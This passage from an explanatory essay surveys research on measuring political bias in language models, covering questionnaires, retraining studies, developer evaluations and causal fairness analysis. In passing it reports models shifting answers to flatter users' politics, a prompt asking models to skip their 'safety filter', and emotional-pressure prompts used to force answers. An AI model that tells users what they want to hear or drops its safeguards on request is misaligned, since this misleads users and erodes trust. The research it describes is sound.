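If the right-wing party changes its position to "strongly agree" before an election, the midpoint moves to 0 and the model's measured lean doubles, though the model hasn't changed. A party can thus make a model look more biased by becoming more extreme. The median voter's position is harder to move, but it is unclear why a model should repeat what most people think, particularly when they are wrong. Silence is a standard that doesn't depend on polls or party platforms. It is attractive for questions about abortion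 but odd for questions about racial superiority, which few of us would want a model to decline to answer.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a contributor asks whether a future model with a perfectly central score would be neutral or just biased towards centrism. Such a model would still have opinions, and people on both the left and the right would reject them. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible for AI and offers eight techniques for approximating it. That seems right if neutrality means a position that favours nobody's view, since each point that a test treats as neutral needs its own defence.

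### From a lean to unequal errors

In an influential early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues tried to connect political lean with unfairness. They placed 14 language models on the compass, ranging from BERT (an early Google model) to GPT-4. The models occupied all four quadrants. BERT and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models, perhaps because they were trained more on books and less on web text.

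Feng and colleagues then took RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained copies of it further on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. Most copies' scores changed only a little, but the social score of the copy trained on left-leaning Reddit posts fell from RoBERTa's original +2.97 to −3.03. They next trained four of the partisan copies to recognise hate speech and misinformation. The table gives these four copies' percentage scores for recognising hate speech against five of the ten groups in the study.

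| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning copies were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning copies were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. On misinformation, each side was stricter with the other side's media. For instance, the left-leaning copies missed more false statements from CNN and the *New York Times*.

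These are differences in how well a program protects people, so they are a matter of fairness in a way that a position on the political compass isn't. They are also small and not entirely consistent. On hatred of men, the two right-leaning copies differ from each other more than any left-leaning copy differs from a right-leaning one in the table.

It is less clear that the lean caused the unequal errors. Both came from the extra training text, which could have changed the model's opinions and also, separately, its familiarity with the insults that people use against particular groups. The copy that moved six points on the social axis recognised hate speech almost exactly as well overall as the original RoBERTa, with a balanced accuracy of 88.78 percent against 88.74. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the hateful and the harmless texts.)

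Debevc and colleagues used the same collection of hate speech to test eight more recent models, but they changed the models' politics with instructions instead of training. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −7.42 on the economic axis when told to be a Marxist and +6.94 when told to support laissez-faire. Yet political roles shifted the models' estimates of the probability that a text was hateful by at most about 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no role, every model was best at recognising hatred of LGBTQ+ people or Christians and worst at recognising hatred of women or Black people. These results suggest that anyone worried about unequal protection should measure it group by group, because a model's compass score is a poor substitute. They don't refute Feng and colleagues, since playing a role is a shallower change than retraining.

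### Answers under pressure

A compass position may not be a good measure of opinion. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice among the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of their ten models never chose an answer, and one chose only once. The model that answered most often did so for only about three-quarters of the propositions. Of the 100 non-answers the researchers read, 95 stated that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

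The researchers then increased the pressure by adding to the prompt that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose an answer and, in the final version, that their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now chose an answer for most propositions, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. If a model picks a side only under this kind of pressure, we learn little about what it would tell an ordinary user.

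Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Mistral 7B, a small French model, scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on each proposition and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" each one, where the first number is the economic score. A similar change moved GPT-3.5 by about three points. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass in 2020.

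Finally, Röttger and colleagues had the two models write short pieces, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed with them when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition. This one-sided pattern suggests that the models tended to agree when choosing from the list, whatever the proposition, which has more to do with the format than with politics. The researchers recommend testing models on the tasks people use them for, checking that the results hold when the prompts are reworded, and limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting of the test.

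Some researchers still defend the questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the compass because it allows consistent comparisons on a large scale, and cites earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant however the question was worded. The questionnaires seem to measure the direction of a lean more reliably than its size. But they resemble each other, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how models behave on other tasks. Barmettler's models, for example, leaned left on a questionnaire but voted like centrists on real referenda.

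### How stable is the position now?

Debevc and colleagues addressed the problem of wording by averaging results over 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other prompt features. They tested four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. They also reversed the order of the options and of their labels, because a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would otherwise score about +4.4 on the social axis and look authoritarian regardless of the propositions' content.

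On average, the larger models leaned left and libertarian, as earlier models had. Switching between the fourteen languages tested often moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One variant of the prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this raised agreement with the proposition on racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale, and agreement with the one on astrology by 1.20. The prompt probably made the models more likely to agree with any statement they were given, which is hard to describe as a change of ideology.

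The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero. Debevc and colleagues counted how many of its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction and found 50 percent on both axes, exactly what guessing would produce. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70 percent. A developer who wanted a central score could therefore get one that looks like moderation from a model whose answers don't depend on what the questions mean.

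The researchers also told the models to be centrists. For the largest Gemma model, this cut the share of extreme answers on economic propositions from 61 percent to 21 percent, but the share of answers that pointed left fell only from 71 percent to 64 percent. The model had mostly replaced "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" with milder versions of the same opinions. This brings its score closer to zero but makes very little difference to someone who rejects those opinions.

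In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) instead tested how far a model's answers change with the politics of the person using it. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, extending a set of 20 by the philosopher Jan Lester. Before each question they showed the model up to nine other political questions with answers that were all left-wing or all right-wing, and compared the results. Most models changed their answers more when shown more examples, mainly on economic freedom. Telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position usually had less effect.

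Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions, so that "yes" now meant less freedom. Most models shifted more than before, but in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Alternatively, the examples may have changed how likely a model was to say "yes" to any question, although the researchers had mixed "yes" and "no" answers to try to prevent this. Only Gemma 2 and two small versions of GPT-5 behaved as expected. When the researchers mixed both kinds of question in six languages, the GPT-5 models again adapted on both axes, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, hardly changed in English.

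A model that adapts in this way has no single position for a questionnaire to measure. Suppose it scores −4 with left-wing users and +4 with right-wing users. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is zero, even though it gave nobody a centrist answer. It may be flattering everyone, which is a different fault from favouring one side. A model that adapts only to conservatives, as Timoneda found Grok did on abortion, treats users unequally, and averaging its answers would hide that too.

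### What developers measure instead

The companies that make the models have largely given up on questionnaires for judging them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts, which range from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of fault, which OpenAI calls axes:

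- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- Political refusals: declining a political request without a good reason.

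OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The company reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent, which would put it between 0.07 and 0.10. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses concern recipes, code and other nonpolitical topics, so the figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

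In OpenAI's test, charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. This might be unequal treatment, but one prompt in a pair may also be more provocative than the other. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't protecting a country that is "being invaded". To test for unequal treatment, OpenAI would need pairs that differ only in their politics.

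Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for even-handedness, which means responding to opposed requests with equal depth, quality and willingness to help. It combines 150 topics in US politics with nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or finding supporting research. This gives 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair come from opposite political sides, though they can't be perfect mirror images.

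Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test in which a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades pairs of responses. The grader judges whether the first response is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The grader also checks each response for refusals and for how far it acknowledges opposing views.

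In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent, GPT-5 on 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 on 66 percent. The Claude models had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so they may partly explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

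Later Claude models have done about as well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, puts that model within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7 percent of the time, less than either of the other two, and acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

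With scores this high, the direction of the remaining pairs matters most. A score of 95 percent leaves about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, however those 68 are split. If the left-wing response is better in half of them and the right-wing response in the other half, the model is a little inconsistent. If the left-wing response is better in all 68, the model has a small but systematic slant, and systematic departures are what Kelly means by bias.

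### When the graders disagree

Anthropic checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent among human graders in a similar exercise. But when graders rate nearly every pair even-handed, they will often agree by chance. If two graders each called nine pairs in ten even-handed at random, they would both say "even-handed" for 81 percent of pairs and "uneven" for 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent.

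The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which it describes as moderate agreement.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, or in which both responses were helpful but one argued much better. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Anthropic suggests that the two graders weighted parts of the same instructions differently, with Claude giving more weight to equal substance and presentation.

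This resembles the disagreement between graders A and B about rent control. The graders apply different ideas of what it means to treat two people equally, and neither grader is necessarily favouring a party. A developer has to choose between those ideas before the test can produce a score. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to what a user would care about, since someone who asked for an essay and got a remark about the issue's complexity has not received equal help.

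### Opinion, service, coverage and error

These are all called tests of political bias, but they detect different things. In the table, "held opinion" means a view the model expresses as its own, and "unequal service" means some people get worse help or protection than others.

| Measure | Held opinion | Unequal service | One-sided coverage | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass and similar questionnaires | yes | no | no | no |
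| Change in answers with the user's politics (Bianchi and colleagues) | yes | only if one side gets more accommodation | no | no |
| Detection of hate speech and misinformation, by group or source (Feng and colleagues) | no | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI: personal political expression | yes | no | no | no |
| OpenAI: asymmetric coverage | no | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI: escalation, invalidation and refusals | no | only if the rates differ between sides | partly | no |
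| Anthropic: even-handedness | no | yes | no | partly |
| Anthropic: opposing perspectives | no | no | yes | no |
| Anthropic: refusals | no | only if the rates differ between sides | no | no |

A model can do well in one column and badly in another. OpenAI's overall score combines several of these faults, so two models with the same score may need different corrections.

Acknowledging opposing views isn't always good, either. Anthropic treats a higher rate as better, and counts any response that scores 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of hedging. But at 5 the reader can hardly make out a position, which is a strange goal when someone has asked the model for a persuasive essay.

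Factual error gets the least attention. Anthropic's grader uses accuracy as one criterion when a user asks for an explanation or analysis, but it compares two responses, so two equally inaccurate ones could pass. OpenAI's test covers how a model presents political views and has no separate score for factual errors. A user who is told something false about immigration has a serious complaint, even if people on the other side are told equally false things.

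### What even-handedness leaves open

Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI expects balance where there are multiple legitimate viewpoints. Both standards require someone to judge which disagreements are reasonable, and so which questions deserve even-handed treatment. Taking test topics from party platforms is a practical way to begin, but it lets the parties decide what is contested. If one party began to deny a well-established fact, the test could include the denial as a viewpoint. The test might also never include a serious moral question on which both parties agree.

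In Bianchi and colleagues' materials, for example, the left-wing position on climate change is that human action causes it, and the right-wing position is that it is a natural process. This pair is fine for their purpose, which was only to make models adopt each side's outlook. But a test of even-handedness that used the same pair would reward a model for treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Whether the government should tax fossil fuels heavily depends partly on values, so the case for equal treatment is much stronger there.

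The type of request matters too. If two users on opposite sides each want a persuasive essay, a model can write equally good essays for both, even if one side has the weaker case. But if they ask what research supports their positions, and one side has forty sound studies while the other has two, an honest model will give the first side a longer and more convincing answer. A grader looking for equal depth and evidence may mark the pair as uneven, and the model could raise its score only by padding the shorter answer or leaving out part of the longer one.

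Declining to answer can be a mistake even when it looks impartial. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the standard stereotype benchmark on which GPT-4 had done well. Anthropic reports that on the questions that included enough information to answer them, Sonnet 5 was right only 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from answering "cannot be determined" when the text gave the answer.

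## Can a model rate two parties differently without being biased?

Suppose a language model reads speeches from political debates and scores each one out of 10, and one party's speeches score higher on average. Anthropic's even-handedness test uses requests that match as closely as possible, but real speeches from two parties can differ in many other ways. One side may have argued more clearly or interrupted less. To decide whether the gap is a bias, we need to know why the speeches scored differently.

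### How party can affect a score

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, analyse such gaps with a diagram that they call the standard fairness model. It has four elements:

- X is the protected attribute, here the speaker's party.
- Y is the outcome, here the score.
- W stands for mediators, which X influences and which influence Y in turn. Civility is a mediator if parties teach their politicians to be more or less civil and the language model rewards civility.
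- Z stands for confounders, which influence both X and Y. Legal training is a confounder if it draws people towards one party and also makes them better at arguing.

Three kinds of path can connect party (X) and score (Y). On the direct path, X → Y, the model scores a speech differently because of the party itself. On the indirect path, X → W → Y, party changes something about the speech (W), and that changes the score. On the spurious path, X ← Z → Y, a common cause (Z) affects both party and score, so the two are correlated even though party has no effect on the score.

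Zhang and Bareinboim split the gap between two groups into a part for each path. Let x₀ be party A and x₁ be party B. E[Y | x₁] is the average score of speakers who belong to B. Y(x₀) is the score a speaker would get as a member of A, and W(x₁) is how civil, clear and so on the speaker would be as a member of B. Y(x₀, W(x₁)) is then the score of someone whom the model treats as a member of A but who speaks like a member of B. The total gap and its parts are:

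- Total variation: TV = E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀]
- Spurious effect: SE = E[Y(x₀) | x₁] − E[Y | x₀]
- Indirect effect: IE = E[Y(x₀, W(x₁)) | x₁] − E[Y(x₀) | x₁]
- Direct effect: DE = E[Y(x₀, W(x₁)) | x₁] − E[Y | x₁]

These fit together as

TV = SE + IE − DE.

The formula subtracts DE because DE is what B's speakers would gain if the model treated them as members of A and their speeches stayed the same. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes it as the advantage a group would have gained without direct discrimination. If we write out the right-hand side, the hypothetical terms cancel and leave B's average minus A's, so the formula holds however the model computes its scores.

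Now suppose that the model gives every civil speech 8 and every uncivil speech 5, whatever the party. In party A, 70 percent of speeches are civil, and in party B, 40 percent are. The averages are

A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1

B: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2

If party influences civility and there are no confounders, SE is 0. DE is also 0, because moving a speech from B to A without changing its words would not change its score. The indirect effect is 6.2 − 7.1 = −0.9, which is the whole gap. (If civil people were simply more likely to join A, civility would be a confounder and the 0.9 would count as spurious. There would still be no direct effect.)

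Now suppose the model applies a double standard, giving uncivil speeches 5 when they come from A but only 4 when they come from B. B's average drops to 5.6, and the gap grows to 1.5. B's speakers would average 6.2 if the model treated them as members of A, so the direct effect accounts for 0.6 of the gap and the indirect effect for 0.9. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a mirror-image formula that starts from A's speakers. They are uncivil less often, so B's harsher standard would lower their average by only 0.3, and the indirect effect would account for the other 1.2. Both calculations are correct. There is definitely a direct effect, but how much of the gap it explains depends on which party's speakers the calculation starts from.

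Equal averages don't show that a model is fair either. If the model took 0.9 points off every speech by A, both parties would average 6.2, but A, the more civil party, would be penalised for its name. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, direct and indirect effects of about 80 percentage points each cancelled almost exactly. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a firm where women do better work than men, but direct discrimination in favour of men cancels the women's advantage.

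### Does the model judge civility evenly, and should civility count this much?

The civility example assumed that the model detects civility equally well in both parties. Without that assumption, different models can produce the same averages. Before any deduction, all three models in this table give civil speeches 8 and uncivil speeches 5. Each model's average rating is 7.1 for A and 6.2 for B.

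| Model | Speeches that are civil (A, B) | Speeches the model rates as civil (A, B) | Deduction for belonging to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 70%, 40% | 70%, 40% | none |
| Deducting | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 0.9 |
| Mishearing | 70%, 70% | 70%, 40% | none |

The consistent model applies one standard to parties that behave differently. The deducting model openly penalises B. The mishearing model interprets some remarks as rude when B makes them but not when A does, much as one grader in the rent-control example read a disliked author's proposal less generously.

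An analyst might try to isolate the effect of party by comparing only speeches that the model rated as equally civil. This would expose the deducting model but miss the mishearing one, because its unfairness is already in the civility ratings. To catch that model, she could change the party label on a speech and see whether the civility rating changes. She could also have people rate the speeches without knowing who gave them. If the model was reacting to a regional way of speaking, which is a form of proxy discrimination, the human ratings would be the better check, because changing the label wouldn't change how the speaker talks.

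Even if she finds that the model judges civility evenly, people can still disagree about whether civility should be worth three points. If it were worth one point, with civil speeches scoring 7 and uncivil ones 6, the averages would be 6.7 and 6.4, and the gap would shrink from 0.9 to 0.3. Someone who thinks debates should help voters compare policies may want to reward civility heavily, while someone who thinks anger is an honest response to injustice may want to give it no weight. This is a principled disagreement, and the model can't be neutral on it, because giving civility no weight is also a view about how much it matters.

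### GPT-3.5 on the presidential debates

In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) applied the standard fairness model to real debates. They took transcripts of 47 US presidential and vice-presidential debates going back to 1960, cut them into overlapping slices of about 1,900 words, and drew a random sample of 150. The slices included 122 speakers, some of them audience members. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rate each speaker from 0 to 1 on 103 attributes, such as clarity, respectfulness and how well the speaker argued. They used a separate prompt for each rating, more than 80,000 queries in total. They also recorded five attributes of each slice, such as its topic, and 21 facts about its context, such as the year and the speaker's party.

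Democrats scored higher on average than Republicans, but the strength of the link between party and score depended on how the researchers worded the question. The researchers calculated the overall score by averaging the answers to four questions.

| Question about the speaker's arguments | Correlation between score and being a Democrat |
|---|---|
| What is their quality? | 0.47 |
| How well does the speaker argue? | 0.38 |
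| Do they increase the chance of winning the election? | 0.35 |
| Do they improve the quality of the debate? | 0.17 |

Squaring these correlations shows that party accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in scores on the first question but only 3 percent on the last. The two questions sound similar, so a researcher who asked only one could have reported substantial political bias or hardly any, depending on which one they chose.

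To see what might lie between party and score, Jenny and colleagues built an activity dependency network, a method that other researchers had developed to study financial markets. It starts from the partial correlation between two attributes i and k, which is the correlation that remains after removing what they share with a third attribute j:

PC(i, k given j) = (C_ik − C_ij × C_kj) / √((1 − C_ij²)(1 − C_kj²))

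Here C_ik is the ordinary correlation between i and k, and likewise for the other pairs. The dependency of i on j is the average drop in i's correlations when j is taken into account:

D_ij = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (C_ik − PC(i, k given j))

N is the number of attributes, and the sum runs over every attribute k other than j.

For example, the overall score had a correlation of 0.43 with being a Democrat. Suppose that respectfulness correlated at 0.7 with the score and at 0.5 with being a Democrat. Controlling for respectfulness, the partial correlation between party and score would be (0.43 − 0.35) / √(0.51 × 0.75) ≈ 0.13. This drop of 0.30 would count towards the score's dependency on respectfulness.

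Jenny and colleagues drew the strongest dependencies as arrows, and none ran directly between party and score. The score was linked mainly to formal qualities of the arguments, such as objectivity and coherence. They conclude that simple correlations may exaggerate direct bias, and that at least part of the gap probably arises indirectly, through other attributes. Politicians choose their parties, so the parties may really differ in how their members argue. They also found that GPT-3.5 gave little weight to emotion. If one party's speakers rely more on a quality that counts for little in the score, they will get lower scores even if their party has no direct effect on it.

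If emotional speeches win votes, a model that ignores emotion will make mistakes when predicting elections, and researchers can check its predictions against the results. But whether emotional appeal makes an argument better is a question of values, which researchers can't answer with election results.

The study makes indirect effects plausible but doesn't establish them. All 103 speaker attributes are the model's own ratings, so a model that misjudged one party's civility would look as if it were responding to civility. A dependency network also can't distinguish a cause from a side effect. Suppose that GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats, and that this raised both their scores and their respectfulness ratings. Scores and respectfulness ratings might then each correlate at 0.43 with party and at 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation between party and score would be 0.20, so taking respectfulness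 into account would lower the correlation by 0.23. The network would show that the score depended on respectfulness, even though favouritism had raised both.

To check their results, Jenny and colleagues resampled their data 2,000 times and found that the ten strongest connections reappeared 85 percent of the time. This shows that the pattern is fairly stable, but not that it is causal. As a second check, they gave the model a value for an attribute, raised or lowered it by 0.1, and recorded how the model's score for the speaker changed. The results resembled the network's. This check is closer to an experiment, but it changes only a number in the prompt, not the speech itself. It shows that the model links respectfulness with arguing well, but not whether that link explains the gap between the parties.

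Each party also has only one presidential candidate per election, so a gap between parties may be a gap between a few individuals. The researchers did not test whether the ratings change when the same speech appears under another speaker's name, which would have been the most direct test of favouritism.

A developer who assumes that the whole gap between two parties' scores is direct discrimination might fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, until the scores are equal. Jenny and colleagues sensibly warn that this can change associations that were fine before, because the model may use the same associations for many tasks. If it learns from this training that civility doesn't matter, it may start to mark school essays differently or tolerate more abuse when it moderates a forum. They also warn that nobody can check every later use of a general-purpose model. They did not fine-tune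 a model to test whether these side effects occur.

### Newer models and changed names

A less cautious paper, *LLM-POTUS Score* (2024), proposes using language models to evaluate presidential debates and calls the models "unburdened by emotional or partisan attachments". Experiments that change only the stated source of a text give reason to doubt this. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no source was given, but their judgements shifted systematically when one was.

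Such experiments measure the direct path, but an effect they find may not be bias, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) show in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They gave two GPT models and two Llama models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each shown without a party label and with each of four parties' labels. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The Green label made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, while the label of the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. Human coders in an earlier experiment showed a similar pattern, but the effects were smaller and the two centrist parties' labels made no difference.

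One of the statements is "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." This could mean almost anything, so a reader who knows the Freedom Party's record has good reason to interpret it as a call for restrictions. The party label is evidence of what the speaker means, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers recognise that models use it as context. The label's effect would be much harder to defend if the statement were perfectly clear, or if the model were judging the quality of an argument.

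Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tried to rule out real differences between politicians as an explanation by writing sentences that already contain the answer. In one, financial disclosures reveal that a politician kept undisclosed business ties, so the right label is "conflict of interest" whoever the politician is. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into such sentences and tested 16 open models. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians averaged 0.040 and right-wing and far-right ones −0.052, in standard deviations of the scores that different names received in the same sentence. This gap is small, about the same size as the gap favouring women over men. Larger models tended to show stronger effects, while instruction-tuning weakened them.

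The researchers caution that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. But knowledge about a politician shouldn't matter when the sentence itself settles the question, so this result is better evidence of a direct political bias than anything in the debate study. An earlier experiment also suggests such a bias. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences and found that seven models rated the sentences more negatively when the name belonged to someone on the right or far right. Replacing the names with invented ones made the models more consistent, but not completely consistent.

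Sometimes a model is supposed to respond to the speaker's name. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had an open OpenAI model play hundreds of imaginary people reading 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each post appeared with no author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 compared with showing no author, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing characters penalised Sánchez least, and right-wing characters penalised Feijóo least. Real voters care who is speaking, so a model that ignored the names would do this task badly. It should be judged on whether it reacts as voters do. Yeste and colleagues found that the model ranked the leaders in the same order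 as Spanish opinion polls but did not match the polls closely enough to replace them.

Changing names can also produce implausible texts. Yeste and colleagues flagged 46 percent of the posts as implausible under at least one of the leaders' names, for instance because the writer was defending the government. A debate study that put a challenger's name on a president's speech would have the same problem.

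Without such a change, researchers can measure only the total gap. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had nine models respond to 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition parties in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. This could be prejudice against Russians, or it could come from what the posts say, because a model that objects to invasions in general would respond differently to the two sides.

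A direct effect also depends on which mediators the researchers measured. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to 1,424 news articles to find out how an article's tone about Donald Trump affects judgements of its ideology. For both expert human annotators and language models, hardly any of the effect went through the article's tone about politics in general, so nearly all of it counted as direct. But "direct" here means only that the effect did not go through that one mediator. If a study of debates measured civility but not clarity, any influence of clarity could look like a direct effect of party.

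### Who decides which paths are acceptable?

Even a complete decomposition would not show which effects are unfair. Zhang and Bareinboim describe all three paths as possible forms of discrimination, but in one of their examples it is hard to see what anyone did wrong. An imaginary company hires people solely for their education, which they treat as a legitimate criterion. In this society education makes people less religious, so the company hires no believers. The whole gap is spurious, and a rejected believer could accept that the company had used a reasonable standard.

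*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced a term for the judgement that the diagram leaves out. It calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along a path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

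Their example is a dispute about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjusting for this they did slightly better than men. If the choice of department is a resolving variable, the case against the university mostly disappears. But someone could reject treating it as resolving if, for instance, schools had steered girls away from the subjects with more places. Both sides could agree on every admission figure and still disagree about whether there was discrimination.

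Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two attitudes. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it, while a benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy for the attribute. In our example, the sceptic would want a reason for rewarding civility, while the benevolent observer would object only if there were reason to think that civility was a proxy for party. The choice of attitude determines who has to make the case, which matters a lot when the evidence is weak.

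They also prove that agreeing on the resolving variables is not always enough. Different causal structures can produce the same records of attributes, features and outcomes, so in general no test that uses only those records can determine whether a decision shows unresolved discrimination. This is a serious obstacle for anyone studying old admissions files, but less so for researchers studying language models, who can change the party label and run the model again. They would still have to decide whether civility should count as a resolving variable.

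Nearly everyone would accept factual accuracy as resolving, and so agree that if one party's speakers made more false claims, they should get lower scores. Nearly everyone would reject accent as resolving. People are more likely to disagree about civility. Two people could accept that the model has no direct party effect and an indirect effect of 0.9 through civility, but disagree about whether the indirect effect is a bias against B that needs correcting. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that causal language can make such value judgements more explicit. It allows these two people to see that they disagree about civility and not about how the model works.

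They would disagree about remedies for the same reason. Zhang and Bareinboim discuss policies that deliberately add a direct effect to offset a gap left by other paths, and they count such a policy as narrowly tailored if the direct advantage is no larger than that gap. In our example, this would allow a bonus of up to 0.9 points for each of B's speeches. Someone who accepts civility as resolving will call the bonus a bias in favour of B, while someone who doesn't may well call it a correction.

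Further research might reduce disagreement about how much civility should count. If uncivil speeches turned out to inform voters just as well as civil ones, anyone who rewarded civility because they thought it helped voters compare policies would have a reason to give it less weight. But someone who thinks politicians owe their opponents courtesy, whether or not it helps voters, would have no reason to change her mind.

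## What goes wrong when debiasing treats disagreement as a defect?

Two people can leave a disagreement about how much civility should count unresolved, but a developer can't, because the model has to give civility some weight when it scores a speech. If a test reports the gap between two parties as a bias, the natural response is to debias the model by changing its data, training or outputs to reduce that gap. Jenny and colleagues warned that such retraining could damage the model's other work. Even without side effects, the developer would need to know whether the gap was an error, because methods designed for stereotypes affect opinions rather differently.

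### What the methods change

One method adds swapped examples to the training text. If the text contains "he became an engineer", the developer adds "she became an engineer", so that both appear equally often and the model is less likely to link the job with men. This suits cases like the name penalty in hiring, where people agree that the swapped feature should make no difference.

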